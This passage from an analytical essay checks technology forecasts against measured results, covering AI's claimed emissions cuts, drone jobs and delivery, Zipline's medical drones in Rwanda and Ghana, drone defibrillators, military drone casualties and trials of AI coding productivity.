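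Degot and colleagues described two clients, neither of which cut its emissions by as much as 5 percent. A steelmaker used AI to control its production and cut emissions by 3 percent, or about 230,000 tonnes a year. An oil and gas company cut its emissions by 1 to 1.5 percent, or 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes. These figures imply total emissions of about 350,000 tonnes, which is very low for what the article calls a major company, so the percentage probably refers to a single site.

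Degot and colleagues explained that the steelmaker was already efficient, and calculated that the industry could save 5 to 10 percent. That may be right, and a 3 percent cut is still useful. But companies that hire consultants to install AI are likely to be the ones with plenty of data and obvious waste. Their results are a poor guide to how much AI could cut emissions from cattle, deforestation or home heating, which are also part of the world total.

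The definition of AI was also broad. Dannouni and colleagues included "advanced analytics", such as software that adjusts a building's heating to the weather forecast, so some of the savings would have come from programs that few people now call AI. The meaning of the percentage varied even within BCG. A partner quoted in Sustainability ME News' *87% Leaders Believe AI Is Critical in the Fight Against Climate Change* described it as 5 to 10 percent "of the required emission reduction". If the world needs to halve its emissions, that is half as much as 5 to 10 percent of total emissions.

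The analyst Ketan Joshi traced the number back to the sentence about clients. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), he reports that Google was still using the number in April 2025, in policy recommendations for the European Union.

#### Better-documented projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimated more carefully in its report *Energy and AI* (2025) that widespread use of existing AI applications could save about 5 percent of energy-related emissions in 2035. That is less than BCG's range, since it excludes sources such as farming, and it is for five years later. The IEA's forecast is also conditional, but the agency presented it that way. In a presentation quoted by Joshi, it argued that the savings could "far outweigh" the emissions from the extra electricity, even with some rebound, but only "if we were to put in place the right conditions" for widespread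 use.

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimated how much AI could cut emissions from power, food and transport, which together produce nearly half of the world's emissions. They compared these cuts with the added emissions from data centres running every kind of AI. This is the right comparison, but both the cuts and the added emissions are projections.

Joshi's 2026 audit, which environmental campaign groups commissioned, collected prominent claims about AI's climate benefits and checked the evidence given for them. Only 26 percent cited published academic research, and 36 percent cited nothing. The rest relied on weaker sources such as company websites. *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), a summary by the Green Web Foundation, one of those groups, called 74 percent of the claims "unproven". That figure includes every claim without an academic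 citation, which is a crude test. A saving that a company measured but described only on its website would count as unproven, while a claim that cites Stern and colleagues passes even though they measured nothing.

More importantly, the audit found that most of the claims concerned older, narrower kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images or forecast demand. Joshi found no example of a consumer chatbot or image generator that had led to substantial, verifiable cuts in emissions. Yet in scenarios for 2030 by the equipment maker Schneider Electric, generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as the older kinds. A steelworks could have its control software without a chatbot, so the savings from that software don't causally offset the chatbot's emissions.

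#### What the meters show

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, much of it for computing other than AI (*AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, Enlit World, April 2026). Joshi cites an estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao that AI caused 33 to 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions that year. The range is wide partly because Google, Microsoft and Meta don't publish how much of their growing energy use is for AI.

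Google's emissions were 48 percent higher in 2023 than in 2019, according to The Independent's *Google blames AI for growing emissions that threaten its climate goals*. The company repeated the 5 to 10 percent forecast in the environmental report that disclosed the increase.

These emissions are small next to the promised savings. AI would have offset them in 2025 by cutting between 0.06 and 0.15 percent of the 53 billion tonnes that BCG used as the world total. Even if BCG's forecast is far too high, AI could still reduce emissions on balance, at least until data centres grow much larger.

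Nobody has measured whether adopting AI cuts companies' emissions. The steelmaker's 3 percent cut is a before-and-after figure from the consultants who did the work. A proper measurement would compare companies that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't, and would count any extra production that followed. The steelmaker also saved $40 million. If it used the money to lower its prices and sold about 3 percent more steel, its emissions would return to their earlier level, though total emissions could still fall if the extra steel replaced dirtier steel from elsewhere.

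## Drones: deliveries, jobs and civilian casualties

The American drone industry's best-known forecast dates from March 2013, when hardly any business could legally fly a drone in the United States. AUVSI, the industry's trade association, wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to open the airspace. Its *The Economic Impact of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration in the United States* (2013) forecast an economic gain of $82.1 billion between 2015 and 2025 and 103,776 new jobs by 2025.

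### Where 103,776 jobs came from

The airline analyst Darryl Jenkins and the economist Bijan Vasigh produced the forecast. They expected farmers to buy most of the drones, to photograph and spray crops. To estimate sales, they telephoned 30 people with more than three years' experience in the industry, whose answers suggested about 150,000 farm drones a year by 2020. They also scaled up drone sales in Japan, where farmers had used unmanned aircraft since about 1990, by the amount of arable land, and got 165,000. They settled on 100,000 a year, which they called conservative, and added smaller numbers for the emergency services and all other uses.

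To estimate jobs from sales, they treated about 40 percent of a drone's cost as labour and divided that amount by $40,000 per worker. They then added jobs supported by those workers' spending, such as grocery clerks and barbers. They forecast about 70,000 jobs in the first three years, of which about 34,000 would be in manufacturing and roughly half would be outside drone production.

Jenkins and Vasigh derived the later figures by assuming that sales would double after the first year, grow by half the next year and then rise 5 percent a year. Eight years of 5 percent growth turns their 2017 figure of 70,240 jobs into 103,776 in 2025. The same assumptions reproduce the $82.1 billion. They also give $10.1 billion for 2025, which explains AUVSI's warning that each year of delay would cost the country more than $10 billion. A one-year delay would push that last year outside the forecast period,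 but most of the money would arrive later and wouldn't be lost.

The forecast was unusually explicit about its conditions. The FAA had to admit drones to US airspace in 2015, the economy had to grow by at least 3 percent a year, and Americans had to adopt drones as the Japanese had. The last condition was doubtful from the start because Japanese farmers often work small rice paddies close to houses, while many American farmers have fields big enough for large sprayers and crop dusters.

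Politicians tended to drop the conditions. Oklahoma's governor presented the early results at a press conference with AUVSI's president, according to Oklahoma State University's *Integration Means Jobs, Oklahoma Governor Says* (2013). The Hawaii State Legislature's bill *Relating to Unmanned Aerial Systems Test Sites* (2014) listed the $82 billion and the 103,776 jobs among the legislature's findings. Hawaii's share in the forecast was 245 jobs. Farm states would also get few jobs (189 in Nebraska), because Jenkins and Vasigh allocated them according to where aerospace workers already lived.

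No official statistics count drone jobs the way AUVSI did, so nobody can check the total directly. Most of the forecast's conditions were not met, though they were missed by small margins. The FAA's general rules for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016 and normally required the operator to keep the drone in sight. Economic growth averaged about 2.5 percent.

Sales of farm drones fell much further short of the forecast. AUVSI expected 100,000 sales every year, but Ben Belton and Leo Baldiga of Michigan State University reported that about 5,500 agricultural drones were on the FAA's register in mid-2025, up from about 1,000 at the start of 2024. That count probably leaves out many small camera drones that farmers use to inspect crops. AUVSI had also assumed that all the parts could come from American suppliers, but the Chinese company DJI came to dominate the market.

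More than 400,000 people held the FAA's certificate for commercial drone pilots by 2025, though many of them presumably fly only occasionally. Jenkins and Vasigh left drone services out of their revenue estimates and gave uses such as property photography and pipeline inspection only about a tenth of the market. They seem to have underestimated the work people would do with drones and expected far too much from farms and factories.

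### Amazon's four or five years

In December 2013 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said on *60 Minutes* that drones might be delivering packages to customers in four or five years. Amazon's service, Prime Air, launched in 2022, according to *Amazon Prime Air*, so it was four or five years late. By May 2023, in its first full year, the service had made about 100 of the 10,000 deliveries Amazon had hoped for that year, according to techyes' *Amazon Prime Air hoped for 10,000 drone deliveries this year*.

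The service had made roughly 16,000 deliveries in total by February 2026. In August, Amazon said it had made hundreds of thousands since January and was completing thousands a day, according to Tolomia's *Amazon Plans Drone Delivery Expansion to 500 U.S. Cities by 2026*. It was operating in 11 metropolitan areas and planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, a sixfold increase. The February and August figures are hard to reconcile unless the first was out of date or deliveries rose sharply in the spring.

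Bezos was therefore wrong about the date but right that drone delivery was feasible. Drone deliveries are still few compared with Amazon's other deliveries. Postal Times' *Amazon to scale up drone delivery in 2026, CEO says* (2026) reports that Amazon had delivered more than 500 million same-day packages so far in 2026, so drone deliveries were equivalent to at most 0.2 percent of that number. Bezos's successor, Andy Jassy, now expects drones to deliver 500 million packages a year by the end of the decade. Even if Amazon was already making 9,000 drone deliveries a day in August, that volume would have to grow about 150-fold in four years, or about 3.5-fold each year.

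#### Emissions per parcel

Supporters of drone delivery also expect it to cut emissions, since a small electric aircraft replaces a van. Joshuah Stolaroff, Constantine Samaras and colleagues modelled this in *Nature Communications* in 2018. A small drone carrying half a kilogram would emit 54 percent less per parcel than a diesel truck in California, and 23 percent less in Missouri, where more of the electricity came from coal. For a larger drone, the saving in California would shrink to 9 percent, and in Missouri emissions would rise by half. The model included the extra warehouses a company would need because drones can't fly far.

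Thiago Rodrigues, Samaras and colleagues later measured the energy a small quadcopter used on nearly 200 test flights and published the results in *Patterns* in 2022. They estimated that it would emit 84 percent less per parcel than a diesel truck, which is better than the earlier model predicted. But they measured only the drone's energy use, and the truck's emissions were still an estimate. Amazon's drones are also far heavier than the one they tested.

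Neither comparison shows what happens when a company adds drones to its existing vans. If a van is visiting the street anyway, taking one parcel off it saves very little fuel. And someone who can get batteries in half an hour may stop combining purchases into one order, a form of rebound. But a drone that replaces a special trip to the shops by car could save more than these studies suggest. Nobody appears to have measured the net effect for a commercial service.

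### Blood deliveries in Rwanda

The American company Zipline began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016. Its drones drop the package by parachute and return to base without landing at the hospital. Officials hoped more patients would survive and less blood would be wasted.

In a 2022 study in the *Lancet Global Health*, Nisingizwe and colleagues compared the times of 12,733 drone deliveries to 20 health facilities with estimated driving times. Emergencies made up 43 percent of the deliveries. The average drone delivery took 50 minutes, 79 minutes less than the blood service's own estimates for the road. The time saved ranged from 3 to 211 minutes, depending on the distance and the state of the road. Against Google Maps estimates, the average saving was 98 minutes. The driving estimates may be inaccurate, but only a very large error would eliminate the average saving.

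The study also found that about 7 fewer units of blood expired each month after the drones arrived, a 67 percent reduction after a year, though the uncertainty range was wide, from 2 to 12 units. The before-and-after comparison may also reflect other improvements in the blood service during those years.

#### From minutes to deaths

In *Last-mile Delivery in Health Care*, Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues examined whether drone deliveries reduced patient deaths. They studied 39 public hospitals outside the capital, 29 of which started receiving the deliveries at various dates up to June 2020. Because the start dates varied, they could compare the change in deaths at hospitals that had just joined with the change over the same months at hospitals that hadn't. This would keep a nationwide improvement in care from being counted as an effect of the drones.

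Hospital deaths among women with severe bleeding after childbirth fell by 51 percent, and deaths among trauma patients fell by 30 percent, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Wasted red blood cells fell by 40 percent, compared with 67 percent in the earlier study, though the two studies covered different hospitals and blood products.

Several checks support the finding. Drones should help most where they arrive fastest, and that was broadly the pattern:

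| Hospital's flight time from the drone port | Change in death rate, bleeding after childbirth (percentage points) | Change in death rate, trauma (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | −3.03 | −0.62 |
| Second quarter | −1.63 | −0.93 |
| Third quarter | −2.19 | −0.44 |
| Longest quarter | −0.37 | −0.21 |

For the farthest two groups, the changes could be due to chance. Hospitals near the ports also transfused more blood, especially platelets and plasma, which Rwandan hospitals can't store. Here the extra use is how the system saves lives, so subtracting it as rebound would be a mistake. Jeon and colleagues also looked at three conditions that blood deliveries shouldn't affect, and found no significant change. That check is weak for HIV, because the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points.

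The large percentage reductions correspond to small numbers of deaths at each hospital. Before the drones, an average hospital treated three women a month for this kind of bleeding, and about one a year died. Jeon and colleagues estimated that drones prevented 0.05 of these deaths and 0.24 trauma deaths per hospital per month. Over 29 hospitals, that comes to about 17 mothers and 84 trauma patients a year. The trauma figure may be too high because admissions also seem to have fallen. Applying the lower death rate to the usual number of patients gives about 60. With either figure, Zipline probably saved dozens of lives a year in these hospitals, and the evidence for this is better than the evidence behind most forecasts of lives saved by self-driving cars.

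Zipline (2022) publicised a reduction of "up to 51%" while the study was still a preprint. *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services*, a 2026 review, treated the figure as unconfirmed because it had appeared only outside peer-reviewed journals. The journal *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* has since accepted the study, so that objection no longer applies, but no independent team has replicated the result.

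### The bill in Ghana

Zipline expected to serve 2,000 health facilities and 12 million people in Ghana from four centres, and the government contracted for 600 deliveries a day, according to the World Economic Forum's *Drones are helping Ghana’s mothers fight yellow fever* (2019). The network later grew to six centres.

In December 2025 the health minister, Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, questioned whether Ghana was getting value for money. Rainbow Radio's *Ghana pays $528,000 monthly to Zipline under a take-or-pay contract* (2025) reports that the state owed $88,000 a month per centre however much it used the service. Each delivery would therefore cost about $20 at the planned 150 deliveries a day from each centre, and about $80 at a quarter of that volume. Akandoh said the original understanding was that government money wouldn't directly fund the service.

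Akandoh also said that only 4 percent of deliveries were emergencies and that 12 percent of the service went to hard-to-reach places. He said the rest was largely non-critical goods, including textbooks and condoms. Zipline's country manager, Daniel Kwaku Merki, replied that only one flight in 20,000 carried items such as condoms, and that agencies under the health ministry had requested them (MyJoyOnline reported the exchange). Both men could be roughly right about the flights, because a routine vaccine delivery is neither an emergency nor frivolous. Judging the cost requires knowing whether a van could have made the same deliveries, which neither set of figures measures.

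Merki also claimed that the service had saved 10,000 lives. That is about 1,500 a year since 2019, many times the Rwandan estimate. Ghana's network serves far more facilities and carries vaccines as well as blood, so the claim could be true, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing deaths as Jeon and colleagues did. *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa* reports a simulation of maternal care in Ghana that found 130 early deaths averted, at $107 per year of healthy life gained. This implies a total cost of about $400,000, less than Ghana was due to pay for one month of all six centres, so the simulation must cover only a small part of what the country was buying.

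Three Zipline centres closed in late 2025 over arrears that MyJoyOnline put at 174 million cedis. A task force then gave Health Minister Akandoh an assessment comparing health indicators before and during the service. Mensah's *Health Minister receives report on Zipline Medical Drone Service* describes the assessment's scope but not its findings. Zipline is still expanding elsewhere and plans at least 20 more African centres within two years, according to allAfrica's *Zipline Hires Uber Executive to Lead Expansion Across Africa* (2026).

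### Defibrillators by air

When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 percent with each minute before a defibrillator delivers a shock, according to *Deployment, dispatch, and delivery* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A drone that brings a defibrillator before the ambulance arrives could therefore save lives. *Unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) in out-of-hospital-cardiac-arrest* (Claesson, Fredman and colleagues, 2016) simulated drone flights to the locations of past cardiac arrests around Stockholm. The simulated drones arrived before the ambulance in 93 percent of rural cases, by 19 minutes on average, but in only 32 percent of urban cases, by a minute and a half on average.

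In real flights in western Sweden, drones often arrived before the ambulance, but typically by only a few minutes. *Automated external defibrillators delivered by drones to patients* (Schierbeck, Hollenberg and colleagues) reported a small pilot in which drones beat the ambulance in 64 percent of cases, with a median lead of 1 minute 52 seconds. *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival* (Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger trial in 2021 and 2022, in which five drones covered about 200,000 people. When the drone came first, its median lead was 3 minutes 14 seconds. Neither trial tested the remote countryside, where the simulation had predicted a 19-minute lead.

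The larger trial also shows how many things have to go right after the emergency call:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Suspected cardiac arrests in the area | 211 |
| Drone took off | 72 |
| Drone delivered a defibrillator | 58 |
| Drone arrived before the ambulance | 37 |
| Of these, real cardiac arrests that the crew treated | 18 |
| Bystander attached the drone's defibrillator | 6 |
| Patient received a shock from it | 2 |
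| Patient alive after 30 days | 1 |

*Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care*, a 2026 review, argues that the low number of flights mainly reflects restrictive rules and shouldn't count simply as a technical failure. Closed airspace and no-delivery zones accounted for 39 percent of the missed flights, but bad weather and technical faults, which changing the rules won't fix, accounted for another 37 percent. Faster drones also wouldn't help much in the 12 real cardiac arrests where the defibrillator arrived first and nobody attached it. Some of those patients may have had no one with them who could leave to fetch it.

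The one survivor received a shock from the drone-delivered defibrillator 44 seconds before the ambulance crew reached the patient's side. The crew would have needed some time to attach their own defibrillator, so the drone probably brought the shock forward by a minute or two. That improved the patient's chance of survival, but the patient might well have lived anyway. Cheng and colleagues found no other documented survivor in the studies they reviewed up to March 2026.

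### Fewer civilian deaths in war

The military forecast is that armed drones will kill fewer civilians than other weapons. This is plausible because a drone can watch a target for hours and carry a small missile, and its crew are in no danger, so they need not fire in haste. John Brennan, Barack Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in June 2011 that US counterterrorism strikes had not caused a single "collateral death" for nearly a year. In May 2013 Obama said that conventional aircraft and missiles were far less precise than drones and likely to cause more civilian casualties.

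Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, studied classified records of air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The Guardian reported in July 2013 that he had found drone strikes there were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who led a group that campaigns for civilians in conflict, argued that better training for drone crews could help reduce these casualties.

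This is the most direct comparison of drones and jets available, and its result is the opposite of what was promised. But outsiders can't examine the data. If commanders sent drones after people in villages and jets to support troops in open country, some of the difference would come from the targets. The result also covers only one year of one war.

Long observation didn't prevent a mistaken drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021. The U.S. military followed a car for about eight hours, concluded that its driver was preparing an attack, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Military leaders at first defended the strike, but the Pentagon admitted the mistake after journalists investigated. An Air Force review attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war.

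#### Disputed counts

In July 2016 the US government reported that its 473 strikes outside active war zones between 2009 and 2015, most of them by drones, had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. Independent groups' estimates for the same period ranged from just over 200 to about 900. The government said it had intelligence unavailable to the groups, and denied that it counted every man of military age as a combatant. The groups relied largely on press reports and local sources, which can wrongly describe a fighter as a civilian or repeat a false claim.

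By the government's figures, civilians made up between 2 and 5 percent of the dead. That would be a low share for a modern war, but it doesn't show whether drones spared civilians, because we don't know what would have happened without them. Each drone strike might have been replaced by a bombing raid or a ground offensive, which could have killed many more people, or by no attack at all.

Strikes may also become more frequent when they are cheap and politically easy, a military version of the rebound effect. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 strikes, largely by drones, in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under Obama, compared with 57 under George W. Bush. If a drone strike kills half as many civilians as the attack it replaces, doubling the number of attacks brings civilian deaths back to the original level.

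#### The American paper of 2018

The United States extended the promise to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. In March 2018 it submitted a paper on their humanitarian benefits to the UN weapons talks in Geneva. The paper described munitions that disable themselves if they miss, software that helps commanders notice civilians or predict a strike's effects, and more accurate automated targeting. The United States also argued that an uncrewed machine can wait before returning fire because no soldier's life is at stake.

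Several of these benefits don't require a weapon that chooses its own targets. A human commander could use the software that detects civilians, and the operator of a remotely piloted vehicle can hold fire just as well. The paper gave no estimate of how many deaths such weapons would prevent, or by when, so it can't be scored as the AUVSI forecast can.

Most armed drones are remotely piloted. In Afghanistan, including Kabul, people decided whom to attack, so the casualties there are only limited evidence about autonomous weapons. Software might avoid some of the errors those people made, and Lewis later argued that artificial intelligence could reduce civilian harm by catching misidentified targets. Software could also repeat one error across many weapons at once, as it did across Waymo's cars at closed freeway lanes. Measuring how autonomy affects casualties per attack would require records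 of autonomous and human-directed attacks on similar targets, and no military has published such a comparison.

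## AI coding tools: predicted and measured speed

Software development is one of the few fields where researchers have recorded a forecast and then measured the outcome on the same tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial with tools from February to June 2025. Experienced programmers expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, but it made them slower. Those tools are now long out of date, so the trial is no guide to how fast people program with AI at the end of 2026. It is still the clearest record of how wrong a forecast of time saved can be, even when the forecasters know the work well.

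### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code. The developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

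Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. Developers could use any AI tool, or none, for 136 tasks, and could not use generative AI for the other 110. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

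The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting a job into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

The researchers also described the study in detail to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, and paid them for accurate predictions. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result were as follows:

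| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The measured figure has an uncertainty range of 102 to 139 minutes. The exact size of the slowdown is therefore unclear, but AI saved no time even at the favourable end of the range.

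The developers' forecasts of task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect, and their average estimate of that effect changed by only four percentage points after many hours of using the tools.

The screen recordings offer a partial explanation. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle slightly more often. Some said working with AI took less effort, and easier work may well feel faster. But Becker and colleagues found only mixed evidence that the developers were trading speed for ease.

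### How METR estimated the effect

The simplest estimate compares average times. By that measure, tasks took 34 percent longer with AI. But the coin flips had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty, using the developers' own forecasts. In simplified form, they fitted this equation to the data:

log(time taken) = a + b × (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0) + c × log(forecast time without AI)

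b is the effect of AI on completion time for tasks of the same expected length, and e^b − 1 converts it to a percentage. A b of 0.174 is a 19 percent increase. Logarithms make the comparison proportional, so a task that runs 20 percent over its expected length counts about the same whether it is short or long.

The adjustment removed almost half of the raw slowdown, but Becker and colleagues got similar results when they tried several other methods. They also had to fill in missing times for a few tasks that had not completed review, and how they did so made little difference.

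### Objections to the trial

Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, so the others may have been slow because they were still learning it. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who already knew Cursor, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These results weaken the learning explanation but don't rule it out, because the study had only 16 developers and the researchers warned against relying on subgroups.

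The developers also knew when they were allowed to use AI. Some admitted using it more than usual because they were in an experiment, but those who reported normal use slowed down about as much. People who depended heavily on AI may have avoided a study in which they couldn't use it half the time, which would bias the result against AI. This was a minor concern in early 2025 but became serious later.

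It's less clear how far the result applied to other developers, even at the time. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and knew their projects extremely well. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that their contributors shared. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Developers starting a small new project or working on unfamiliar code would face few of these problems, and the researchers said they might well be much faster with AI. Some people cited the trial as proof that AI slows programmers down in general, but METR had not claimed this.

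### Trials that found gains

Earlier trials had given good reason to expect a speed-up. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. According to *Dear Diary* (2024), 95 professional programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript in the experiment, which took place in spring 2022. Those with Copilot needed 55.8 percent less time. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sell Copilot. The task is a bigger problem because, as Becker and colleagues point out, it was very basic, unlike most software work, and probably similar to a lot of the text on which the AI had trained.

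In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task of the kind a large company would need. AI cut the time they took by about 21 percent, though the range of uncertainty was wide.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied everyday work, whereas both of those experiments used a single set task. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave an AI coding assistant to randomly chosen developers, starting in 2022 at Microsoft and in 2023 at the other two. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6 to 46 percent. If the developers' hours didn't change, they spent 21 percent less time on each task, the same as at Google.

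| Trial | Tools from | Work | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2022 | One simple web server | −56% |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–2023 | Everyday work at three companies | about −21% (calculated from tasks completed) |
| Paradis and colleagues | 2024 | One complex set task | −21% |
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | Developers' own tasks in projects they knew well | +19% |

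The only slowdown came with the newest tools, so better technology in the earlier trials can't explain the difference. The type of work and the developers' experience probably explain much of it. A programmer who knows a project thoroughly can often make a change faster than they can describe it to an AI and correct the answer, while a newcomer saves the time needed to find the right place in the code. METR's developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Less experienced developers at the three companies gained more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*.

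The studies also measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted the tasks developers completed once they had the tool. Becker and colleagues object that such counts can rise when people merely break their work into smaller pieces, but nobody has shown that this happened at the three companies. The study by Cui and colleagues also has the advantage of a much larger sample, with nearly 5,000 developers compared with 16.

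The experts who forecast METR's result may have been using this earlier research. Their predictions of 38 and 39 percent are about halfway between the 21 percent at Google and the 56 percent in the Copilot experiment. Those would have been sensible forecasts for an average programming task, but METR had told the experts it was studying veteran developers on large, mature projects.

### Developers who wouldn't give up AI

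METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI now seemed to save time. Tasks took the ten returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, and the range ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new recruits, the saving was 4 percent, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both ranges include no effect, and METR considered the data unreliable.

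Developers in the study had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 many were unwilling to. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the other six, saving two hours, or 20 percent. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps, the researchers see seven tasks and a saving of half an hour, or 7 percent. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

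METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline to take part. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how much time they had spent on each task.

METR (2026) concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the real saving. That conclusion is likely but not certain, because it assumes developers know which tasks AI speeds up most, and the first trial gave some reason to doubt their judgement. Still, a developer who expects to save 18 hours out of 20 would have to be very wrong for the saving to be zero.

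### Newer models and a new design

Researchers can avoid the problem by letting everyone use AI but giving them different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a small pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the progress that those with Opus 4.6 made in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

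The pilot compared two models and had no group without AI, so it can't establish how much time either one saves compared with working unaided. But even if Opus 4.6 had slowed people down as much as the tools of early 2025 did, Fable 5 would have made them about 1.5 times as fast as working unaided. That figure would apply only to this task, which is unusually well suited to AI because a program can time the script after each change and keep the changes that help.

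Surveys suggest much larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, how AI had affected their work. The median respondent said it made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

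Both answers could be right. If a researcher uses AI to build a chart tool in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, the task went ten times faster. But if the researcher would never have built the tool without AI, then AI saved no time and added an hour of work that may not have been worth doing. This is a rebound effect in coding. Unlike an extra mile in an empty taxi, an extra piece of software can be useful, so discounting all of it would also be wrong.

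METR also describes the survey's weaknesses at length. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents put the increase in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between felt and measured speed in the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR (2026) made similar objections to a staff survey that Anthropic cited in a report on the risks of its models. The sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

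Looking back, the respondents estimated that the value multiplier was 1.3 in March 2025, during METR's first trial. They expected it to rise from 2 in March 2026 to 2.5 in March 2027. That forecast will be difficult to score without a better measure than another survey of the same people.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, but he didn't specify whose code. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it.

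The first part clearly failed as a forecast about programmers in general. In January 2026, four months after the latest date he had given, AI was writing about 20 to 40 percent of the code in most businesses other than Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

The prediction was closer to correct for Anthropic itself. In an interview about seven months after making it, Amodei said it was "absolutely true" within the company, then qualified this to "on many teams" when the interviewer asked again. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at about 50 percent of merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's shared codebase. Counting scripts that were run once and thrown away would bring the figure closer to 90 percent, but few people would have understood the forecast that way. Fortune judged the prediction largely true for Anthropic because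 AI had written almost all of Claude Cowork, but one product is weak evidence for a claim about the whole company.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the company's merged code as of May 2026. If "more than 80" means less than 90, Amodei's forecast was at least eight months late at the company most likely to fulfil it. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so his forecast was still much more accurate than a prediction that the share would stay small.

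### From code to time to finished work

How much time AI saves an engineer depends on the share of code it writes, how long that code takes to check, and how much of the engineer's work is coding. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on design, meetings and reviewing other people's work, and AI starts writing 90 percent of the engineer's code. If the AI's code takes none of the engineer's time, the same work takes 22 hours, making the engineer 1.8 times as fast. If checking and correcting it takes half as long as writing it would have, the work takes 31 hours, and the engineer is 1.3 times as fast. If checking and correcting it takes longer than writing it would have, AI makes the engineer slower. Redwood Research similarly guessed that engineers would be less than twice as fast with AI writing 90 percent of their code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce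 code that hardly matters.

Counting lines of code has the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledged that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

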